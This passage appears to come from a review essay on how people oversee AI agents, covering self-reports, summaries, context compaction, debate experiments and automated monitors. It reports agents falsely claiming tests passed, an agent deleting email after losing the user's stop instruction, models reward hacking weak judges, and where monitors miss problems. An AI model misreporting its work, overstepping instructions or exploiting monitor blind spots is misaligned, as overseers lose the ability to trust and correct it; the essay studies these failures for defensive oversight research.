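The model accepted 67% of the 99 claims, while the hand coding accepted 36%. The two agreed on 56% of the claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most disagreements favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and rejected seven that the hand coding accepted.

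Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore publish the 35.3% figure but draw no conclusion from it about how often agents make false claims. They can't get a better rate from the hand-coded sample, because it contained only difficult claims, chosen to cover each of the model's verdicts. The failed check is less of a problem for the omission figure, because a lenient model finds too many matches, which would make omission look lower than it is.

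One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request when it had only looked up information about existing work. An overseer could have caught either false claim in under a minute by searching the log for the relevant command.

### Whether the right things are left out

A summary has to leave things out, because a report that covered all 59 actions would be about as long as the log, and few overseers would read it. A better test than completeness is whether the report contains the facts that would change an overseer's decision.

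Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* by asking questions instead of counting actions. Their agents worked through 37 Python tasks in four stages: investigating the problem, fixing it, running tests and assessing the remaining risk. A model wrote questions about the failures, decisions, risks and other facts in the record, and 4,799 of the questions were usable. A model then answered the same questions from different material.

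| Material the model could read | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | not given | 92.7% |

Assuming six characters a word and Brysbaert's average reading speed, the first row takes about five minutes to read and the second about 18. An overseer would gain at most 22 points by reading for the extra 13 minutes, and the terminal still lacks much of the full record.

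Even on the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the final reports supported 57% of the answers, while the full record supported 92%. The gap was about as large on questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor (55% and 91%), which suggests that the missing information was not all trivial. No human supervisors rated the questions.

In one task, the agent found that in certain set-ups, changing a password could later cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its reports did not explain this risk. More often, the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail to answer the question. Two human annotators classified 55% and 59% of the missing information this way. Adding another brief mention did not help, but adding evidence from the record did.

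When asked, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. An overseer who suspects a problem can therefore learn a lot by asking about it, but someone who has read only the report may have no reason to ask.

The study's main weakness is that one model, HY4-preview, carried out the tasks, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. That could favour details found only in the full record. When the researchers rebuilt the measurement with DeepSeek's model, the gap was 39.8 points instead of 40.7, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain it.

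### Summaries of what the agent read

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study covers what agents did, not the content they read. An agent could report every web search accurately and still misstate the contents of the pages. Studies of AI-written summaries provide some evidence on this, but in most of them a person gives a document directly to a model.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as "the drug helped 60% of the patients in this trial" becoming "the drug helps patients". They also counted changes from past to present tense and findings turned into recommendations.

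Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one for 65 of the abstracts, and for 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models stayed much closer to the originals. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in expert summaries. But many readers would not call a change of tense an error, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader wording.

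*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC, tested AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%) and included claims that the cited page did not support. Another 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, and 14% lacked necessary context. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. The broadcasters also had an interest in the subject, since they were judging how the assistants used their own journalism.

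More recent work on long documents finds that models leave out important facts more often than they invent them. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave 12 models the files of 100 civil rights cases, ranging from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They used a 26-item checklist to compare the models' summaries with ones by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the checklist in its prompt. About two thirds of the details it gave matched the experts' (66.6% precision), and it included just over half of the details the experts gave (55.3% recall). The models did especially badly on items that appear in few cases, such as settlements.

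Medical summaries also omit facts more often than they invent them. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five inventions. In their own study, two doctors examined up to ten suspected omissions from each of 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. This was not a full count, because the doctors checked only the omissions that software had flagged.

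| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek |
| EBU | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 |
| Dou and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-oss 20B, three Qwen3 models, two Gemma 3 models |
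| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

These models are all at least a generation old, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The studies show mixed trends. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to generalise more than older ones, but in the BBC's tests the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Omissions seem more likely to persist than invented claims, because every summary has to leave something out.

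### When the agent works from a summary

Agents also depend on summaries of their own work. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents compact their context by having a model summarise the conversation so far.

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. By her account, which Willison reproduced, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It kept running commands to clear out old email while she sent repeated messages telling it to stop.

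In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar task 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted email without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the user's instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the missing instruction did not explain all of them. In the wider tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

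*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions in SWE-chat and found that compaction dropped 19% of them. It dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

The same researchers gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.7. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which does not include prohibitions.

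The observed cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not explain it. But compacting more often barely affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so an overseer who judged those agents by their results would have had no sign that a rule was missing.

The most effective remedy is to keep such instructions separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's constraints and attach them to the compacted context, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that compaction raised violations of standing rules from 0% to 30% across seven models, and that carrying the rules over intact brought the rate back to 0%. This works for rules that someone has written down, but it cannot preserve a warning buried in tool output unless the program flags it as important.

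### Who writes the summary, and for what question

Whoever writes a summary must decide what matters before the reader has seen the material. One solution is to state the question in advance. Dou and colleagues had models read case files in sections and extract each checklist item, which raised recall by an average of 28 points over the top models' ordinary summaries.

Xu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they added different kinds of summary to agents' reports and scored them on facts that a reader could not otherwise infer. An ordinary summary recovered 3% of these facts, and a targeted summary of about the same length recovered 11%. A summary that covered specified categories recovered 60%, but it was more than three times as long as the ordinary one. Overseers can therefore learn somewhat more by asking for specific information, but to learn much more they still have to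 read more.

Lin and colleagues used doctors' own summaries instead of a checklist. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors would include, then had it list the ones an AI summary had missed. Screening a summary took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents. Hospitals have decades of doctors' summaries to train such a model on, but there is no comparable archive of what experienced overseers want to know about an agent's work.

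The text being summarised can also bias the summariser. If a misleading page has biased an agent's conclusion, a second model that reads the same page may repeat the bias. Chen showed that hostile text in an agent's context can make compaction more likely to drop a rule. Links to the original passages let the overseer check a summary without relying on its wording, but they are useful only if the passage supports the statement, which it often did not in the EBU's tests. Links also don't show the overseer which facts the summary omitted.

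Another problem with self-reports is that the agent under review writes them. Even an honest agent, if it has misunderstood its task, will describe its work in terms of that misunderstanding. The green ticks in the Magentic-UI study had the same weakness. One possible remedy is to have a separate model write the summary from the log. Xu and colleagues tested rewrites based on the full record and found that they supported correct answers about eight points more often than the original reports, at a similar length. This improvement closes only a small part of the 41-point gap.

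A second model could instead check the agent's summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a model to find faults in AI-written clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, explain that omissions are harder to find because a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Their method changes one fact in the source and measures whether this makes the summary less likely, but someone still has to choose which fact to change.

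### Summaries in layers

Anthropic has combined several of these remedies to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-layer system. A model first condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. It then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user, and cites representative interactions that a person can open.

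The second layer can reveal patterns that no single interaction would. Clicking a button on a website might be ordinary testing, but thousands of similar clicks may be advertising fraud. The summariser works from a list of harms with examples, and it is also instructed to flag obvious harm that the list doesn't cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm that was not on the list. Anthropic has withheld the exact prompt to make the summariser harder to attack.

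Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-layer summaries, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original interactions. They rated 96% as accurate enough and 98% as complete enough to judge harm. These rates are far better than those for legal and medical summaries, probably in part because the task was narrower. A summary could have minor gaps and still pass, and the company was rating its own system. The post gives no such rates for the second layer, which Anthropic says is harder to assess.

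When the reviewer agreed with a second-layer summary that suggested misuse, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions, which could reveal things the summary had missed. But the post describes this step only for users whose summaries looked suspicious. If a summary had left out the one harmful interaction and made a user look harmless, the reviewer would have had no reason to open the originals.

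## Experiments in which the judge has not read the text

Someone who has read only a summary usually can't tell what it leaves out. Some experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know or can do more than their supervisor, deliberately put a judge in this position. The judge answers questions about a long story without reading it, helped by people or AI models that have read it. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often the judge gets them right with this help.

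### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A story of that length takes 21 minutes to read at Brysbaert's estimate of average reading speed. General knowledge rarely helps, because the plots are invented. The judge chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

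A judge's score is hard to interpret without a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is the score of judges who see only the question and the two answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a baseline of 60% for people and 48% for AI models, where guessing would give 50%. The ceiling is the score of people with unlimited time to read the story, which was 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Even careful readers don't reach 100%, because a few of the questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct.

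The judge gets help in one of two forms. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random, and so defends the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

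An adviser could still invent a scene, and a judge without the story would have no way of knowing, so the experiments include quotations that the judge can trust. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be exact quotations, highlighted in yellow. Khan and colleagues' software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched. A judge who sees a verified quotation knows that the words are in the story, but not what comes before or after them.

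### A question about an alien ship

In one of the stories, an alien ship carries a group of human captives. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes the arguments over a question about the ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering the captives unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them.

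The argument for the wrong answer is that the ship's masters are probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed and the ship warns that its masters "will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition". The quotation is genuine but fits both answers equally well. It misleads only because the judge cannot read the rest of the story.

The opposing debater replies with another line, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." This nearly settles the matter, because bounty hunters would have little reason to study their captives. The debater also points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, but the judge in a debate can notice that the side defending the bounty-hunter answer, which has every reason to find a mention, has not produced one. In a consultancy with an adviser defending that answer,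 the line about examining the captives would probably appear only if the judge thought to ask what the masters wanted.

### From no benefit to a large one

Arguments did not help in the first experiments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer each question. The workers could always search the story. Sometimes they also saw short extracts chosen to support each answer, with or without a written argument for each side. They did best with extracts but no arguments, and worst with only the story.

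The two-turn experiment added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per decision. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. The arguments may have added little because the judges had access to the story.

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, who took turns as judges and advisers, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, and judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through and the participants changed over time.

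Judges also stated how confident they were, and were scored by log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who immediately gave each answer 50% would score −1. After continuing three times, a judge who put 90% on the right answer would score −0.30, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer would score −3.47. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges in consultancies scored worse on average than if they had given each answer 50% at the start.

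In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. An error could fall into more than one category.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, drafted 16 versions of each argument and had a model pick the most persuasive. With these stronger advisers, debate clearly beat consultancy.

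| Judges and advisers | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people advised by people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: people advised by GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: people advised by GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues: models advised by GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

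The results in the table can be compared by how much of the gap between baseline and ceiling the help closes. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, debate closed 28 of the 29 points between 60% and 89%. This overstates the benefit of debate, because the 89% comes from other readers and a broader set of questions. If careful readers could have answered every question correctly, debate closed 28 of 40 points, or 70% of the gap, and consultancy closed 45%.

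In the same study, human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Choosing more persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, apparently because a more persuasive adviser with no opponent is better at defending wrong answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later found a small benefit from training models to win debates, again with judges who could not see the story.

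### What the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues also tested the quotations separately, using a model as judge. The judge's accuracy fell when the advisers could only argue, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest when they could only quote, and adding arguments to the quotations helped the side that was wrong. Similarly, in the first crowd-worker experiment, extracts helped and arguments did not. In both cases, most of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge a few relevant sentences.

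Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) support this reading with a much larger experiment in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, though all their judges were models. On three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with either consultancy or no help. But every judge did best when it could read the article. On tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

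### How often the adviser is right

An adviser who is wrong half the time makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, leaving judges right in 60% of those cases. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, which implies about 88% with honest advisers. If these rates stayed the same and the adviser were right in a share *q* of cases, accuracy would be 0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*), which reaches debate's 84% when *q* is about 0.86.

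Kenton and colleagues' results fit this calculation. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one on 88% of the hidden-article questions, and judges were more accurate with that adviser alone than with a debate. However, a single adviser convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for an overseer whose job is to catch faults. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. At the human rates above, a judge would accept four of the wrong answers after a consultancy and about two after a debate. The judge would also reject about 14 right answers after a debate, compared with 11 after a consultancy. Whether the extra rejections are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do.

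Most overseers of agents don't see a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a consultancy judge. The agent's final message presents one side, and the overseer has to think of what to ask.

### Human judges and newer models

More recent experiments with human judges have replaced the stories with real-world claims, on which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with advice from GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

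A single adviser could do more damage than the averages show. In the 140 consultancies where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that overseers are more likely to defer inappropriately when they believe a system knows more than they do, as someone whose agent has read the documents normally would.

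*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 507 participants across five set-ups, with a newer adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

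The final score of 57.6% is not far above guessing, even though the adviser was much stronger than the one used in 2024, when the score was 88%. The earlier judges had practised for weeks, had passed a selection test and had no beliefs to overcome. They also had verified quotations, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden source to quote from. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered most.

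Confidence was also a weaker guide to accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study than in Khan and colleagues'. In the Khan study, 94% of judgements were right among the 65% that people were surest about. In the Carro study, 75% were right among the surest 28%, taken from a pool that also included group discussions.

A model is not a safe substitute for the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests without implanted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

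### When nobody has asked the question

All these judges were given the question, an advantage that an agent's overseer usually lacks. They also knew that one of two answers was right and, in a debate, that someone had a reason to dispute the wrong one. An overseer who reads "I fixed the bug and all tests pass" doesn't know whether to ask about the test command, the instruction file or a web page the agent opened an hour earlier. Xu and colleagues' agents could answer nearly all the questions about their own work, but a model with the full record had written those questions.

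Christiano called the underlying problem "informed oversight". An overseer can reliably reward good work only if they know what the agent knows about that work. For example, someone who asks for original art but can't recognise plagiarism may reward a copy.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more formal version. Agent A produces an action *y*, whose real value to the overseer B is U(*y*), and B gives it a reward B(*y*). If A cannot predict where B's reward differs from the real value, its best way to earn a high reward is to do good work. If A can predict the errors, it can earn more by exploiting them. For example, if an honest report is worth 7 and gets a reward of 7, while a report that hides a risk is worth 3 but gets a reward of 8, training on those rewards favours hiding the risk.

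Even a more intelligent overseer may lack a fact that the agent has, so greater intelligence does not solve the problem. *Informed oversight*, on LessWrong, discusses a proposed remedy: letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer would need to understand how the agent thinks and have access to its reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt.

Length is another obstacle. The median call in the Copilot data had about ten times as many words as one of these stories. If a debate had to reveal the same 3.5% of the text, the overseer would read about 1,800 words to answer just one question. That takes seven and a half minutes, which is longer than the mean Copilot turn. A good debater might need fewer words, but Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate works with much larger bodies of evidence.

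Verified quotations are also weaker evidence outside fiction. What a story's narrator reports is normally true within the story, so an accurate quotation is good evidence. A program could check an agent's quotations against its log just as easily, but a match would prove only that the agent read the sentence. A false statement quoted from an outdated instruction file or an attacker's web page would also pass the check.

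### A second model that raises objections

The overseer may not need to think of the questions, because a second model can read the same material and object to whatever looks wrong. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which the second model is also free to endorse the work it reviews. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second endorsed or criticised the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct.

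The judge's score was the average of its separate scores on right and wrong solutions, so accepting everything would earn a poor score. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, compared with hearing only the first model defend its solution, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so an overseer might not need a full debate.

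The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two combinations without a gain, judges tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony and checked much less themselves. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations, and the judges were all models. Elasky and colleagues do cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though people also reported some flaws that did not exist.

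Training can make critics less useful if it rewards them for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only when critiques were limited to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong.

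*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this format raised the weakest model judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3%, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

The critic received a stated problem and a complete solution in both Elasky and colleagues' experiments and the mathematics training. Finding an outdated line or a missing warning in an agent's log is a different task, closer to selecting passages for review. Models are also poor at spotting omissions, and the critic can believe a misleading page just as the agent can.

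Even when an objection is correct, the overseer has to open the passage and check it. Yellow highlighting in Michael and colleagues' debates made this almost effortless, but the judges still missed clear arguments.

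## Automatic flagging and the sampling that tests it

In a flagging system, a second model, the monitor, reads an agent's entire log and sends the overseer only the passages or steps that seem to need attention. The system works on a larger scale than a critic, which examines one finished piece of work.

Three rates describe how well a monitor flags important items. Recall is the share of important items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are important. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

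### Why most flags are false

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 passages, of which 10 matter, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags nine of the 10 passages that matter and about 500 of the 9,990 that don't. The overseer receives about 509 flags, and only about one in 57 marks a passage that matters.

If *p* is the share of passages that matter, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which is 1.8% in this example. Perfect recall would raise it only to 2.0%, because nearly all the flags come from harmless passages. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, or nine false flags in the whole pile, for half the flags to be correct.

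Even the poor version saves a lot of time. At 100 words a passage and Brysbaert's average reading speed, the full material would take 70 hours to read, and the 509 flagged passages about three and a half. But the overseer would spend nearly all of that time on harmless text and would still miss the tenth passage.

### How well monitors do on agents' work

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors of coding agents. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 cases.

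In the first set, SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents describing 100 programs and left the code unchanged. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer mentioned, such as how a scoring program treats unanswered questions. AI models traced each deleted requirement to the code in two independent ways, and human reviewers chose between the results or corrected them.

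The second set, SilentSwap, contains planted faults. An AI model changed five behaviours in each program while the document stayed the same. For example, it might make a program accept answers with a similar meaning where the document required an exact match. Every change had to pass the program's existing tests and fail a new test written to expose it.

FeedbackTrace, the third set, uses real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed. Each session stops just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The monitor had to identify that decision without seeing the objection. A model drafted the reference answers and people revised them, changing the model's choice of supporting evidence in 36 of the 100 sessions. In each of the three sets, two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the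 final answers.

The monitors worked both with the original material and with an "evidence graph", which a program builds without using an AI model. For each session, the program groups each user request with the agent's actions and replies, and links related tasks. Each cell in the table gives the score without the graph, then the score with it.

| Monitor | Omitted requirements | Changed behaviour | Real sessions |
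|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250, 0.326 | 0.403, 0.455 | 0.460, 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275, 0.392 | 0.417, 0.623 | 0.513, 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456, 0.505 | 0.464, 0.671 | 0.480, 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328, 0.331 | 0.294, 0.425 | 0.378, 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376, 0.372 | 0.262, 0.492 | 0.415, 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123, 0.218 | 0.288, 0.408 | 0.258, 0.280 |
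| Kimi K3 | 0.494, 0.558 | 0.555, 0.681 | 0.420, 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481, 0.526 | 0.560, 0.708 | 0.443, 0.518 |

All the scales run from 0 to 1. The first column combines precision and recall, and the second measures the overlap between the lines of code that the monitor pointed to and the lines that had changed. The graph helped in 22 of the 24 comparisons, most of all with changed behaviour. On real sessions, it mainly brought weaker monitors closer to the best ones, and the top score rose only from 0.513 to 0.518.

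Two AI judges gave 1 point for a complete match with the reference answer and half a point for a partial one, and the table shows the average. Because partial matches earn points, a score of about 0.5 on real sessions does not mean that the monitor identified half of the decisions. For GLM-5.3 with the graph, one judge counted 55 failures in 100 sessions and the other counted 66, which implies a complete match in only 45 or 34 sessions.

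The test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the monitor's prompt specified that every session contained one decision to find. But all eight models ran with reasoning off or set low, so they could probably do better. The reference answers have a limitation that is harder to fix, because they come from complaints about decisions that users had noticed themselves. The test therefore includes none of the decisions that overseers would otherwise miss, which are the ones they most need flagged.

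### Deciding whether to flag at all

In a further test, Sun and colleagues did not tell three of the monitors whether there was anything to find. They mixed 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not.

| Monitor | Evidence graph | Flagged, of 50 that needed it | Flagged, of 50 that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 45 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 47 | 42 |
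| Kimi K3 | No | 25 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 29 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | No | 23 | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 27 | 8 |

Without the graph, none of the three models could reliably tell sessions that needed attention from those that didn't. Luna reached 90% recall by flagging nearly every session. GLM-5.3 with the graph distinguished the two groups best, but it missed almost half of the sessions that needed attention.

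Half the sessions in this test needed a flag, and in ordinary use the share would probably be much smaller. If one session in 20 needed a flag, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag 27 out of 1,000 sessions correctly and 152 wrongly, a precision of 15%. Luna would flag 845, so an overseer who read only the flagged sessions would still have to read most of them. These projections are rough because each rate comes from 50 sessions.

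Longer logs made the problem worse. The researchers divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results of the same three monitors. Without the graph, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The graph raised the rate for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

The monitors' main weakness was recognising what mattered, which is also the overseer's difficulty. In every failure on the real sessions, and in about 70% to 80% of failures in the two code-based sets, the monitor had read the relevant events but still did not describe the decision correctly. Better search would therefore not have fixed most of the errors.

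The researchers also built a review system around the graph for Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from publicly documented problems. In one, Codex reported that a live connection to an outside service had passed its checks, but the program had only reused a stored response. With the review system, Codex found this and reported that nobody had tested the live connection. The demonstrations are encouraging, but Codex ran each task only once with the system and once without it. The system also included written instructions on what to check, so the graph may not explain all of the improvement.

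### When the monitor reads the agent's explanation

A monitor may also receive the agent's own account of how carefully it worked. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a confident account made monitors less lenient. They asked five AI overseers to accept or reject restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke exactly one. When it broke one, a customer review revealing the problem was always on display.

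The researchers had all five overseers judge every recommendation under four conditions: no explanation, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through every criterion, and a still more elaborate version that specifically claimed to have verified the criterion the bad recommendation broke. Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the explanation. But when the reviews did not indicate which restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no explanation to 60% with the most elaborate one.

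The study uses two measures from signal detection theory. *H* is the share of bad items that an overseer rejects, *F* is the share of good items rejected (false alarms), and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the overseer tells bad items from good ones. The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], is more negative the more readily the overseer rejects items. As explanations became more elaborate, *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Because *H* was so close to 100%, *d′* depends heavily on a few misses, so the rise in false alarms is the firmer result.

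The increase in wrong rejections came mainly from three open-weight models. The worst, from Alibaba's Qwen family, went from wrongly rejecting 58% of good recommendations to 96%. It was almost as confident when it was wrong (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted a recommendation (94.9). The rates for two versions of Claude Opus rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

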